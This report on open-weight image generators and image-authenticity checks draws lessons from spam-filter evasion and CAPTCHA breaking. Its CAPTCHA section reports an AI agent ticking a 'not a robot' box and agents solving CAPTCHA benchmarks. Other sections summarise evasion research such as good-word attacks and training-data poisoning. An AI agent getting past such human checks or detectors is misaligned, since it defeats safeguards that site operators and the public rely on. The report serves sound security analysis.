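# Open-Weight Image Generators and the Tools People Use to Check What Is Real

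## Open-weight generators and the checks people use on images

An open-weight image generator is an AI model that makes or edits pictures. Anyone can download its trained parameters, called weights, alter them and run the model on their own computer. People can check whether a picture they find online is genuine by looking for signs such as a flaw in the image, an older copy elsewhere on the web or a hidden mark.

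In October 2026 Google opened SynthID.com, a website where anyone can upload an image or video to check for SynthID, an invisible mark that Google's own generators put into everything they make. In *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes*, the journalist Novak (2026) tried it on a fake photograph of Donald Trump and the Texas attorney general Ken Paxton on a golf course with the McDonald's mascot Grimace. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI, had made the picture. The site found no mark. Its result was that a SynthID partner was unlikely to have made the image, but another organisation's generator might have. Only Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean firm Kakao use the mark. Novak expects many people to see "no watermark" and conclude that a picture is real.

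SpaceXAI could at least join the scheme, but no company can add the mark when a picture comes from a model running on somebody's own computer.

### What changes when the weights are public

Most image generators start from random noise and remove it step by step, guided by a numerical version of the user's text, until a coherent picture appears. A guide from the University of Virginia (2026) describes this method, called diffusion, and newer related methods. The weights are the billions of numbers, learned in training, that determine what happens at each step. A closed service keeps them on its maker's servers and sends the user only the picture, so the company can refuse a request, inspect or mark the result, or retire the model. With an open-weight model, the user has a copy of the weights, so the maker can do none of this.

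The German company Black Forest Labs released FLUX.2 in both closed and open-weight versions. It offered the [flex] version through its own website and partners, and put the weights of the [dev] version up for download (Black Forest Labs, 2025). On the closed [pro] version, according to the model card Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 [dev]*, the company itself filters prompts, uploads and outputs, and attaches a signed record to each image. The [dev] version comes with filter software and example code for a watermark, and its licence requires users to run the filter or review images by hand. But these are separate programs, and the generator works without them. For enforcement, the company relies on its licence, takedown requests and the possibility that it will contact known users at random.

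Some safeguards are trained into the weights, which makes them harder to remove. Black Forest Labs filtered its training data and then trained the model further to resist requests for sexual images of children or of people who had not consented. In a final outside test of about 2,800 prompts, the model resisted better than other leading open-weight models. But anyone who has the weights can also train them further. Fine-tuning, which changes what a model does by training it on a small set of examples, is a normal and mostly harmless use of open models. Black Forest Labs recommends a smaller model, Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 [klein] 4B Base*, for doing this on limited hardware. The safeguards are also narrow, since the bundled filters cover only sexual content and infringements of intellectual property. They would not block a believable photograph of a march that never took place.

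A maker also cannot recall weights after publishing them. The official FLUX.2 [dev] page, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, asks users to accept the licence and share contact details, and it recorded about 223,000 downloads in one month. Unsloth, a company that makes software for running models at home, hosts a second copy, Unsloth's *FLUX.2 [dev]*, with the same weights and licence but without that gate. If Black Forest Labs closed its page, the copies already on other sites and hard drives would still work. This makes release controls (rules or choices that limit whether, when or in what form developers publish or host weights) most effective before publication, though lawmakers have also begun to regulate hosting and marking.

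### From Stable Diffusion to the models of late 2026

The line of open-weight image generators began in August 2022, when the British company Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion. Its code added a watermark that users could remove. OpenAI's DALL·E 2, the best-known generator at the time, was a closed service. Black Forest Labs released FLUX.1 in August 2024. Chinese companies then released many of the open-weight models, including Alibaba's Qwen-Image and the smaller, faster Z-Image, and Tencent's HunyuanImage 3.0.

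Blind voting is the best current measure of the quality of open-weight generators. The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis runs the *Text to Image Leaderboard*, where visitors compare two images that different models made from the same prompt and pick one without knowing which model made which. The firm turns the votes into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. The table below gives the ratings as of September 2026. Its last column shows the highest rating among the listed closed models that were already out when each open model was released.

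| Open-weight model | Release | Rating | Best closed model by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Oct 2022 | 455 | 542 |
| FLUX.1 [dev] | Aug 2024 | 841 | 890 |
| Qwen-Image | Aug 2025 | 888 | 1010 |
| HunyuanImage 3.0 | Sep 2025 | 944 | 1028 |
| FLUX.2 [dev] | Nov 2025 | 1000 | 1100 |
| Z-Image Turbo | Dec 2025 | 941 | 1105 |
| Qwen-Image-2.1 | Sep 2026 | 1035 | 1195 |

Under the standard Elo formula, the lower-rated of two models wins a comparison with probability 1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400)). The open model Qwen-Image-2.1 is 160 points behind OpenAI's GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst, so voters would choose its picture about 28 times in 100. The lag in time is shorter than this gap might suggest. Google's Nano Banana Pro, the first closed model on the list to pass 1035, did so in November 2025, ten months before Qwen-Image-2.1. Among the listed models, the gap was narrowest in August 2024,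 at 49 points, and was 160 in September 2026, so the table doesn't support the common remark that open models are closing in.

Newer releases have already overtaken these numbers. The Chinese technology site 爱范儿 reported on 12 November, in *MiniMax H3-Image 发布后，登顶AA文生图、图像编辑开放权重双榜* (2026), that H3-Image, from the Chinese company MiniMax, led the open-weight models on Artificial Analysis. By 28 November, a model from Ant Group with only 6 billion parameters had taken that place, according to Faisal's *Ant Group Open-Sources Ming-Image-0.2-Design* (2026). The closed services' standings have changed too. In the 29 November ranking for art prompts on Arena (2026), a rival voting site, the best open model was still Qwen-Image-2.1, at 86% of the leader's score of 1,422. That percentage is hard to interpret because Elo ratings have no meaningful zero. If it is a plain ratio of the two ratings, the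 gap is about 200 points and the open model would win roughly one in four comparisons with the leader.

For anyone checking pictures, how good open models are matters more than how far they trail the best closed service. By the same formula, voters would prefer Qwen-Image-2.1 to Stable Diffusion 1.5 about 97 times in 100. Voters also reward composition, lettering and how closely an image follows the prompt, whereas a forger needs only a picture that passes for a photograph on a phone screen. The model voters prefer may therefore not be the one that makes the most convincing photographs. Thunder Compute, a company that rents out graphics processors, named FLUX.2 [dev] the strongest open model for photorealism in a 2026 guide written before Qwen-Image-2.1 came out.

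Running an image model on a home computer mainly requires graphics memory. According to NVIDIA, FLUX.2 [dev], with its 32 billion parameters, needs 90 GB to load fully and 64 GB in a mode that loads one part at a time, far more than any consumer card has. Storing the numbers at lower precision cuts the requirement by 40%, and heavier compression lets the model run on an RTX 4090, a gaming card with 24 GB. Smaller models have reduced the need for these techniques. The first Qwen-Image had 20 billion parameters, according to its announcement on Hugging Face, while Qwen-Image-2.1 has 7 billion and a much higher rating. Unsloth's guide *Qwen-Image-2.1* estimates that a compressed version runs in 11 GB and suggests a setup for computers with no graphics card. Martindale (2026), in *Alibaba claims new Qwen Image 2.1 AI model beats Google Nano Banana*, reported that the model makes an image in under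 30 seconds on an RTX 3090, a card from 2020. In October, Black Forest Labs added a 5.6-billion-parameter model that can both generate and edit images, according to gen-ai.news' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026).

Not all open-weight models are practical to run at home. Nvidia published a 30-billion-parameter image model on 25 November 2026, and its reference setup uses four data-centre cards with 80 GB each, according to *英伟达开放Nemotron-Labs-Image-30B-A3B权重，完整框架部分评测超GPT Image 2* (凤凰网, 2026). Video generation is also more demanding. According to Thunder Compute, the small version of Wan 2.2, Alibaba's open video model from 2025, fits in about 8 GB, while the large version needs more than 40 GB for full-quality output. The quality of open video models has also improved quickly. *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (gen-ai.news, 2026) lists at least one open-weight model among the top three in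 blind votes.

### Five ways to check a picture

Advice to the public, such as the overview by Ananda Kumar (2025), in *The Democratization of AI Image Generation*, draws on five checks:

- Looking for flaws: a person examines hands, shadows, lettering and backgrounds for artifacts, the visible or measurable mistakes that a generator leaves in an image.
- Reverse image search: a search engine takes the picture itself as the query and returns earlier or similar copies from the web.
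- Pixel detectors: software estimates from the image alone whether AI made or edited it.
- Watermark detectors: software looks for a hidden signal that a particular generator put into the image when making it.
- Signed records: the viewer opens the file's Content Credentials, a signed record under the C2PA standard that states how someone made and edited the picture.

Fact-checkers often combine these checks. When Facebook users shared a picture of a vast crowd as the Unite the Kingdom march of 16 May, the British charity Full Fact pointed out in *Image of crowd doesn’t show last weekend’s Unite the Kingdom march* that the image had been online since at least February and contained a SynthID watermark, which showed that it came from Google's tools. Either fact was enough to disprove the caption. A new picture from an open-weight model that adds no watermark would have provided neither piece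 of evidence.

### Why one accuracy figure can mislead

A check's recall is the share of AI images that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of genuine photographs that it wrongly flags. Its balanced accuracy is the average of its accuracy on AI images and on genuine photographs, so guessing scores 50%. The base rate, which depends on the situation rather than the check, is the share of AI images among all the images being checked.

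Companies that sell detectors tend to advertise a single number. ScamAI, whose pixel detector appeared in a report by NewsGuard (2026), a firm that rates the reliability of news sources, claims a general accuracy of 95.3%. Suppose this figure holds equally for AI images and genuine photographs, so that recall is 95.3% and the false positive rate is 4.7%. If 100 of 10,000 images come from AI, a base rate of 1%, the detector flags about 95 of them. It also flags about 465 of the 9,900 genuine photographs, so only about one flag in six is correct. If half of the 10,000 images came from AI, more than 95% of the flags would be correct.

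Plain accuracy can also mislead in the other direction. If 1% of images are fake, a program that calls every image genuine is right 99% of the time, but its recall is zero and its balanced accuracy is 50%, no better than chance.

The choice of test images matters just as much, because a detector's recall depends on which generators made them. A SynthID detector may find nearly every picture from Google's generators and none from a model that doesn't add that mark. Rawad Baroud, who runs the detector company ZeroGPT, told NewsGuard that resizing, compression, blur, high contrast and unusual lighting can also make real pictures look artificial to the software. Readers most need to verify photographs from conflict zones, and Baroud said those often have several of these qualities.

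Full Fact (2026) found that Google's checker had labelled five images from politicians as made or edited with AI, although the people who posted them denied it. Google then updated the tool. These cases show a problem, but calculating a false positive rate also requires the number of genuine images that the tool passed correctly. Checking an image once is also not always enough. In January 2026, The Intercept (2026) ran a picture from the White House's X account through Google's checker several times. The first result was that Google's AI tools had altered the image, and the third was that they had not made it.

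### Four questions to ask of each check

Accuracy figures measure how well a check worked when it was tested. Whether it still works a year later depends on how people try to get past it. Email providers have faced this problem for decades with spam filters, and website owners with CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to tell humans from software. The following questions help compare their experience with the checks on images.

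1. What sign does the check read? Some signs are by-products of how generators work, such as a badly drawn hand, and better generators may stop producing them. Others exist only because somebody chose to add them.
2. What does it cost to avoid or remove that sign? The cost may be money, skill, time or a loss of image quality. For SynthID the cost of avoidance can be close to nothing, since a forger can simply choose a generator that never adds it.
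3. Can the attacker test privately? Private testing means trying a fake against the check before showing it to anyone, and it lets the attacker discard every attempt that fails. A public checking site serves this purpose as readily as it serves an honest reader: anybody with a Google, Apple or ChatGPT account can use SynthID.com.
4. What did defenders turn to when the check weakened? They may have repaired it, combined it with others, or begun to judge something else entirely, such as the sender of a message in place of its wording. A check that fails on its own can still be useful if a cheap replacement stands ready.

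## Spam filters and spammers

Spam is unwanted email sent in bulk, usually to sell something or to defraud the reader. People have used filters to catch it since the 1990s. The contest between spammers and filters is unusually well documented, because researchers have measured both how well the filters work and what spammers earn from the messages that get through.

### Scoring a message by its words

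Programmers wrote the rules for the first spam filters by hand. Graham (2002), a programmer and essayist, found in *A Plan for Spam* that a rule against the word "click" caught 79.7% of his spam and wrongly flagged 1.2% of his genuine mail. As he made his rules stricter to catch the last few percent of spam, they flagged more and more genuine messages. After six months, he switched to software that worked out which words mattered.

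The program starts from two collections of about 4,000 messages each, one of spam and one of genuine mail. If a word appears b times in B spam messages and g times in G genuine ones, its spam probability is

p = (b/B) / (b/B + 2g/G)

The factor of 2 makes the filter lean towards letting mail through, because Graham thought that losing a genuine message was far worse than receiving a spam. The program keeps every p between 0.01 and 0.99, and gives 0.4 to a word it has never met. For each new message it takes the fifteen words whose probabilities lie farthest from 0.5 and combines them:

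score = (p₁ × p₂ × …) / (p₁ × p₂ × … + (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × …)

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability with new evidence, applied on the assumption that words occur independently of one another and that spam and genuine mail are equally common. Graham treated any message that scored above 0.9 as spam. On his own mail the filter missed fewer than 5 spams in 1,000 and flagged no genuine message.

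Graham expected this to keep working because spammers could change their addresses and servers but still had to deliver a sales pitch. He thought a good filter would leave them room for little more than a bland sentence and a link, and that spammers would eventually give up because few readers would respond.

### Adding good words

A short spam message might contain two telltale words with spam probabilities of 0.99 and 0.95. The formula gives it a score of 0.9405 / (0.9405 + 0.0005), or about 0.9995. If the spammer adds four ordinary words that occur mostly in genuine mail, each with a spam probability of 0.10, the score falls to about 0.22 and the message reaches the inbox with its pitch unchanged.

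The two telltale words put the odds at 1,881 to 1 in favour of spam, and each ordinary word divides those odds by nine. Three ordinary words are enough to lower the score to 0.72, below Graham's threshold.

Graham's actual filter was harder to fool than this example suggests. In one spam he analysed, more than fifteen words had a spam probability of 0.99, so words at 0.10 would never have entered the calculation. The words that best indicated legitimate mail also differed from person to person. One spam reached Graham's inbox because it happened to mention Perl, Python and his friend Morris's name, but a spammer writing to a million strangers cannot know which words would work for each of them. Graham therefore wanted each user's filter to be trained on that user's own mail.

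A filter trained on everybody's mail is easier to attack. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), trained two common kinds of filter on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. One was naive Bayes, which resembles Graham's method. The other, maximum entropy, also adds up a weight for each word but chooses all the weights together to separate spam from legitimate mail. They then counted how many words a spammer would have to add to get half of the blocked spam through.

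| Test messages sent to the filter beforehand | Words needed, naive Bayes | Words needed, maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 112 | 149 |
| About 3,000 to 4,300 | 59 | 20 |
| About 62,000 to 69,000 | 29 | 9 |

Adding random dictionary words to spam backfired because spammers had already done it so often that the filters had learned to treat those words as a sign of spam. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) likewise reported that random and common words were ineffective.

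When not under attack, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes at the same false positive rate. But it put very heavy weight on some words, so a spammer who could find them needed only nine to get spam past it. Accuracy on ordinary mail poorly predicted how well a filter would do against someone who could test messages on it.

The only remedy Lowd and Meek found that worked was frequent retraining. Before retraining, their attacks got between 63% and nearly 100% of the previously blocked spam past the filters. They then added 5,000 recent messages, in which the spam contained the good words, to the training data and gave them extra weight. The retrained filters blocked practically as much spam as before the attack. This defence helps only if the provider retrains faster than spammers find new words.

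Retraining also lets attackers influence the filter, because some of the mail it learns from is theirs. Nelson showed in 2008 that an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make a filter flag so much genuine mail that it became unusable. A targeted version kept one chosen message out of the victim's inbox 90% of the time.

### A game with costs on both sides

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) modelled spam filtering as a game between the filter and the spammer. Filter designers had usually assumed that spam changes over time, but not in response to filters. In the game, the filter loses a little when it lets a spam message through and much more when it blocks a genuine one. The spammer gains when a spam message arrives but loses something with each change made to it, and so makes a change only if the gain from it exceeds the loss.

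In the experiments, spammers gained 20 points for each delivered spam and lost one for each word they added, so they could add about 20 words before the gain was gone. A plain naive Bayes filter missed 94 of 481 spams before any attack and all 481 afterwards. A second filter calculated which changes would benefit a spammer and checked whether a message could be the result of them. It missed 93 spams and flagged no genuine mail. When spammers could replace words with synonyms instead, the plain filter missed 408 spams and the second missed 164.

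These are best-case results for the defender. They assume that each side knows the other's costs and that the spammer doesn't know the filter has adapted, assumptions that Lowd and Meek called unrealistic. Dalvi and colleagues also ran the game for many rounds, and it never settled. Words that spammers overused became suspicious, so spammers dropped them, and after a while the filter no longer treated them as suspicious.

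In 2006 many spammers began to put their whole pitch, often a tip to buy some obscure share, inside a picture that word filters could not read. By the end of that year some security companies classed a third or more of all spam as image spam. Filter makers added software that reads text in pictures, and spammers responded with speckled backgrounds and bent letters. Filter makers then looked for near-copies of known spam pictures and paid more attention to where the messages came from. Image spam declined during 2007, when spammers moved to PDF attachments.

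### Blocking the machines that send spam

Mail servers can refuse messages without reading them by using blocklists, which are shared lists of the internet addresses of computers known to send spam. In 2008 one widely used list held between 4 and 6 million addresses at any time, according to *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008). Spammers adapted by sending through botnets, networks of hijacked computers whose addresses were not yet on any list.

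In 2008 McColo, a hosting company in California, housed many of the control servers that botnets need to operate. Two internet carriers cut it off that November, after the journalist Brian Krebs had contacted them with evidence about its customers. Worldwide spam fell by more than half almost immediately, but by late March 2009 it was back at roughly its earlier level, according to Google's figures. Some operators had moved their control servers elsewhere, and other botnets had taken over the business of those that had not recovered.

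### Following the money

Kanich and colleagues infiltrated the Storm botnet in the spring of 2008 to find out what spam earned. They ran eight of the machines that relayed orders from Storm's operators to its hijacked computers, and changed the links in some of the outgoing spam. The new links led to the researchers' copy of the spammers' pharmacy site. The copy took no payment details and returned an error at checkout, so the researchers counted attempted purchases as sales.

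Over 26 days the altered campaign sent 347.6 million messages. Recipients' mail servers accepted about 82.7 million of them, and 10,522 people visited the shop. Of those visitors, 28 tried to buy something, or one for every 12.4 million messages sent. Their attempted purchases totaled $2,731.88.

The researchers had handled only about 1.5% of Storm's traffic, so they scaled up their results to estimate what the whole pharmacy campaign took in. They arrived at about $7,000 a day on average, and about $9,500 on days when Storm was sending it. If the campaign had run without a break, it would have brought in perhaps $3.5 million a year, before the pharmacy's share and other costs. These are rough guesses from 28 sales in one campaign. At the going rate of just under $80 per million messages, hiring someone to send the messages behind those 28 sales would have cost more than $25,000, about ten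 times what they brought in. Kanich and colleagues concluded that the campaign was probably profitable only because Storm's owners ran it themselves, and that such thin margins left spammers vulnerable to new defences. Graham had been right that the business depended on response rates, but he had underestimated how low they could fall before spammers gave up.

If spam is a fragile business, it matters which of its parts are hard to replace. For *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues collected nearly a billion links from spam over three months of 2010, visited the sites and made more than 100 purchases. One message, a picture of pills with their prices, led to a web server in Brazil, a payment page in Turkey and a bank in Azerbaijan. The pills arrived from India ten days later.

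Most of these parts were cheap to replace. A spammer could buy a new domain name for under a dollar and rent a new server within hours. Banks were harder to replace because few would knowingly handle payments for such shops, and opening a new account took days or weeks. Three banks handled the payments for more than 95% of the goods advertised in the spam. Savage (2013), one of the researchers, later wrote in a set of slides that taking down domains and websites fails because replacing them costs less than the expected profit.

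Card companies and brand owners put the idea into practice. A brand owner would buy a counterfeit product, use the payment to identify the seller's bank and complain to Visa or Mastercard, which could fine the bank. In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) followed 40 sales networks for two years as this began. A seller that lost its account could lose hundreds of thousands of dollars with it, because banks held back part of the revenue as security. Card sales of counterfeit software collapsed under a focused campaign. Action against the pharmacies was less careful and hurt them less, though some closed and others lost orders or turned to riskier ways of taking payment.

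### Making senders identify themselves

Email's original design lets anyone write any address in the "From" line. Three standards now let a receiving server check that address:

- SPF: the owner of a domain, such as a bank's web address, publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail.
- DKIM: the sending server adds a cryptographic signature, which the receiver checks against a key that the domain's owner has published.
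- DMARC: the receiver checks that the domain in the visible "From" line matches one that passed SPF or DKIM. The owner also publishes what to do if none does: deliver the message anyway, treat it as suspicious or reject it.

These standards show which domain a message came from, but a spammer can buy a domain and pass all three checks. They mainly stop people from sending mail under someone else's trusted domain. A provider can then judge each domain by its record, and a new domain has no good record.

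For years many senders ignored the standards because their mail arrived anyway. In February 2024 Gmail and Yahoo began to enforce new rules for bulk senders, which for Gmail means anyone sending it more than about 5,000 messages a day. These senders must use all three standards, let people unsubscribe with one click, and keep the share of recipients who report their mail as spam below 0.3%. Google later reported that Gmail users were receiving 65% fewer unauthenticated messages, a drop of 265 billion over 2024. That figure measures compliance better than spam, because a shop that starts to sign its newsletter reduces the count just as much as a fraudster who gives up.

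### Spam written by language models

Lowd and Meek noted in 2005 that a list of good words would look suspicious by itself, and that a language model could turn it into natural sentences. Since ChatGPT came out in late 2022, anyone has been able to do this. The security company Barracuda and researchers at Columbia University and the University of Chicago estimated that AI wrote 51% of the spam they examined from April 2025. They trained their detectors using mail from before ChatGPT, which they could assume people had written. The 51% is one detector's estimate for one company's customers, but the steep rise in that share after 2022 is hard to explain unless spammers were using AI.

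The AI-written messages were more formal and had fewer grammatical mistakes than those written by people, which weakens the old advice to look out for clumsy English. Spammers also seemed to use the models to produce many versions of the same pitch, much as they had long done with templates. But a better-written message still has to come from a computer and a domain, and it usually links to a website. Providers now weigh all of these as well as the text.

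Google says that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, or nearly 15 billion unwanted messages a day. At exactly 99.9%, about 15 million a day would still get through. The true number could be higher, because Google can only count the spam that it or its users eventually recognise.

The most damaging messages that get past spam filters often look nothing like bulk mail. In business email compromise, a fraudster poses as a manager or supplier and asks an employee to pay an invoice into a new bank account. The message may be two lines long, with no link or attachment. A message sent from a colleague's hacked account also passes every sender check. The FBI recorded $2.77 billion in losses from this fraud in 2024. Barracuda's study found AI writing in only about 14% of such messages in April 2025, so the fraud evidently worked without it.

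### How far the comparison with pictures holds

A fake photograph is more like that two-line message than like pharmacy spam. Such spam has to get past filters millions of times to earn anything, but a fake picture of a politician or a bombed hospital can deceive people after getting past one check or reaching one audience that never checks.

A detector gives less protection against a forger who can try many times. Suppose it catches 99% of AI images, and a forger makes 100 versions of a fake, each with an independent 1% chance of passing. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attempts are not independent, because a detector that recognises a particular generator may catch every version. However, the forger can then switch to another generator.

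Private testing also takes less effort for a forger. Lowd and Meek judged that sending 100,000 test messages was reasonable to get 10 million spams delivered, but that 10,000 were probably too many to reach 1,000 inboxes. Each test takes almost no effort for someone who can download a detector and run it at home, so a single fake is enough to justify the testing.

Mail providers also have advantages that people checking pictures lack or share only in part. Gmail can detect the same campaign across thousands of inboxes, learn from users' spam reports and refuse delivery, while someone who receives a picture in a group chat has only that picture to go on. Large social networks come closest, since they can find copies across all uploads and label or remove them. But they can't inspect encrypted chats, and their users' reports are less reliable. Most people recognize an unwanted advertisement,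 but few viewers know whether a photograph of a distant war is genuine, so a detector retrained on their reports would learn to flag pictures that people find implausible, whether or not they are fake.

Spammers can also lose more by changing a message than forgers do by changing an image. Replacing a word like "free" may weaken a sales pitch, which is why Dalvi and colleagues assigned a penalty to every change. Tiny changes to pixels can leave a picture looking the same to viewers.

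The lesson about money applies only to fakes that somebody sells or uses to sell something. A fake shop with generated product photographs needs a way to take payments, and so does a site that charges for sexual images of real people, so card companies could act against both, but they have no such leverage over a political forger who doesn't need to collect money.

Judging the sender carries over better, because readers can ask who posted a picture and what else that account has posted, however good the generator was. Requiring proof of origin from everyone would be much harder than it was for email. Gmail and Yahoo could require authentication because bulk senders had a commercial reason to comply and could do so within months. Most genuine photographs online carry no signed record of their origin, so a social network that refused unsigned pictures today would mainly reject real ones.

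## CAPTCHAs and the software that solves them

Around 2000, many spammers got email accounts by using bots, programs that filled in the sign-up forms of free services. Yahoo found bots opening thousands of accounts a minute, so it began showing each new user a picture of a distorted word to type out. People could read the word, but the software of the time could not. Such a puzzle is called a CAPTCHA, short for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart".

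### A test built on an unsolved problem

Nobody can prove that a computer will never pass a test that people pass. In *CAPTCHA* (2003), von Ahn, Blum and colleagues instead used a method from cryptography. Cryptographers often show that anyone who broke a cipher could also solve a famous problem, such as factoring very large numbers, and then rely on nobody knowing how to do that. Similarly, von Ahn and colleagues proved that anyone whose program passed their test could use it to solve the AI problem behind the test, such as recognising an image under many kinds of distortion.

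"CAPTCHA: Using Hard AI Problems for Security" defines a problem as hard if no current program solves it and AI researchers agree that writing one would be difficult. The paper also calls for the test's code to be public, so that an attacker would know everything except the random choices behind each puzzle. If a site relied on a secret stock of pictures, someone could beat the test by copying them, without advancing AI. The paper argues that a public test is useful whether or not it is broken, because it either keeps bots out of websites or leads someone to solve a useful problem.

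A CAPTCHA can be useful even if programs solve some of its puzzles. Suppose people solve a puzzle 90% of the time and the best program 50%. A site that sets ten puzzles and requires at least eight correct answers lets in about 93% of people and 5% of the program's attempts. The number of puzzles needed grows roughly with 1/(β − η)², where β is people's success rate and η is the program's. Halving the gap therefore requires about four times as many puzzles. Once the program matches people, adding puzzles can't separate them, and a stricter pass mark rejects people as often as bots.

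Von Ahn and colleagues knew that many AI researchers expected machines to solve all such problems eventually, so they proposed switching to a new problem whenever a program solved the old one. This can work because a CAPTCHA has to resist programs only while someone is answering it, whereas an encrypted message may have to stay secret for years. But the supply of new problems is limited, because nearly everyone must be able to solve the puzzles in seconds and a computer must be able to create and grade them by itself.

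### From distorted words to photographs of traffic

Yahoo's puzzle, EZ-Gimpy, showed one dictionary word against a cluttered background. Mori and Malik, two computer scientists at Berkeley, wrote a program that compared the outlines in the picture with those of known words. In *Recognizing Objects in Adversarial Clutter* (2003), they reported that it read 176 of 191 images, or 92%. A harder version, Gimpy, required users to identify three words in an overlapping jumble, and the program passed 33% of 24 tests. They considered that enough to make Gimpy useless too, because a bot can try thousands of times.

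According to *Captcha Robustness* (Yan and El Ahmad, 2011), designers commonly aimed for a test that bots would pass at most 0.01% of the time and people at least 90%. Bursztein, Martin and Mitchell thought the target for bots unrealistic and called a scheme broken once a program reached 1%. For *Text-based CAPTCHA Strengths and Weaknesses* (2011), they tested one program on 1,000 unseen puzzles from each of 15 popular websites and services, and it broke 13 of the 15 schemes. Of the puzzles it attempted, it got 2% right on the blogging site Skyrock, 43% on eBay and 93% on the file-sharing site Megaupload.

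The hard part was cutting the picture into single characters, which ordinary software could then recognise. eBay had squeezed its characters together to prevent this, but it always used six digits of nearly the same width, so the program could guess where to cut. The program broke all the puzzles except Google's own and reCAPTCHA, a service that Google runs for other websites. Bursztein and colleagues now publish the paper online with a warning that its attacks and design advice are obsolete, because researchers have since found general methods for breaking text CAPTCHAs.

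Google itself broke reCAPTCHA's text two years later. Its engineers had built a neural network to read house numbers in street photographs without first cutting each number into digits. In *Multi-digit Number Recognition from Street View Imagery using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Goodfellow, Bulatov and colleagues (2013) trained a similar network on millions of reCAPTCHA images. It correctly read 99.8% of 100,000 test images from the hardest category. Spammers could not simply copy the result, because an outsider would have struggled to collect so many labelled examples. Von Ahn and colleagues had predicted that breaking a CAPTCHA would be useful, and the same approach transcribed close to 100 million street numbers for Google's maps, although the work had begun with the maps rather than the CAPTCHA.

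Google's next puzzle, reCAPTCHA v2, asks people to pick out the squares of a photograph or grid that contain an object such as a bus or a crosswalk. Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer (2024) passed it 100% of the time in *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2*, compared with 68% to 71% for earlier attacks. They used a freely available image-recognition model and trained it further on about 14,000 labelled pictures.

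The 100% is the share of runs in which the program eventually passed, not the share of puzzles it solved at the first try. The researchers tested each set-up in at most 100 runs on Google's demonstration page. The model's top guess about a single picture was right 82.4% of the time, but a visitor who fails one puzzle gets another. In the final set-up, the program went through an average of 2.71 puzzles before passing. The one person the researchers compared it with needed 3.50, a difference that could be due to chance.

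In an earlier set-up, the service began setting more and more puzzles after about 20 runs, and the researchers gave up at around 200. The program had not changed, but the service had evidently flagged the visitor. When the browser carried a real user's cookies and history, the average number of puzzles fell from 8.38 to 2.71. Plesner and colleagues concluded that reCAPTCHA v2 depends heavily on the information it has about the visitor.

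### AI agents

These researchers built software for particular kinds of puzzle, but general AI agents, which look at a screen and click and type as a user would, meet CAPTCHAs in the course of other work. In July 2025 a user of OpenAI's ChatGPT agent noticed it ticking a box to confirm that it was not a robot. On Open CaptchaWorld, a 2025 benchmark of 20 modern puzzle types, people solved 93.3% of the puzzles and the best agent solved 40%. Teoh and colleagues presented an agent the same year that solved 60.7% of 2,600 puzzles of 26 types. Models have improved a great deal since then, and even 40% is far above the 1% success rate at which Bursztein and colleagues called a scheme broken.

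Solvers also need less preparation than they used to. The software in *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era* (2026) can pass a puzzle to a small vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input and needs only a written instruction. *Robot Visions* (2026) is subtitled "Breaking reCAPTCHA at Zero Cost and Zero Shot", where "zero shot" means without training on the puzzles.

Some companies now use visual-reasoning puzzles, which require the visitor to work out how the objects in a picture relate to each other. *VIPER Strike* (2026) describes software built to solve these puzzles and reports a test of ten students and university staff aged 20 to 35. Their accuracy ranged from 87.6% to 95.4% across four platforms, and they took about seven seconds per puzzle. On one platform, even young people at a university fell short of the old 90% target, which leaves little room to make the puzzles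 harder.

### How people compare with bots

Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs*, had 1,400 paid participants solve 14,000 puzzles of ten kinds used on popular websites. Distorted text took participants 9 to 15 seconds on average, and image puzzles took 15 to 32 seconds. They got 71% to 81% of the image puzzles right, and 50% to 84% of the text puzzles, or 73% to 93% if capitalization was ignored.

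Searles and colleagues took their figures for bots from earlier papers on CAPTCHA attacks. Those bots were right 85% to 100% of the time, mostly above 96%. They were also much faster than people on every type of CAPTCHA except reCAPTCHA's image puzzles, which took bots 17.5 seconds and people 18. The comparison is rough, because different researchers tested the bots on different versions of the puzzles. Still, the bots would have to be much worse than reported for people to do better.

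The study also found that between 18% and 45% of participants left after seeing the first puzzle, depending on the pay and the set-up. People who met the puzzles while creating an account, as they would on a real website, were 120% more likely to leave than people asked simply to solve CAPTCHAs.

### Hiring people to solve them

Spammers can also pay people to solve the puzzles. The spammer's software sends the picture to a solving service, which passes it to a worker and returns the typed answer. Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues studied this trade as both customers and workers for *Re: CAPTCHAs* (2010). Over about five months they sent eight services up to 28,000 puzzles each. The median answer took 14 seconds, and all but one of the services got 86% to 89% of their answers right. Price made little difference. ImageToText charged $20 per thousand puzzles, while Antigate charged from $1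 and was almost as fast and accurate. Antigate used a similar test to keep out Western customers, asking visitors to type the name of the Russian prime minister in Cyrillic.

Pay for solving CAPTCHAs fell from as much as $10 per thousand in 2007 to between 50 and 75 cents in 2010, as the work moved from Eastern Europe to countries such as Bangladesh and Vietnam. A worker who takes ten seconds per puzzle would earn 50 cents for almost three hours' work. Krebs on Security (2012) predicted that CAPTCHAs would not stop automated sign-ups as long as people would solve them for pennies a day.

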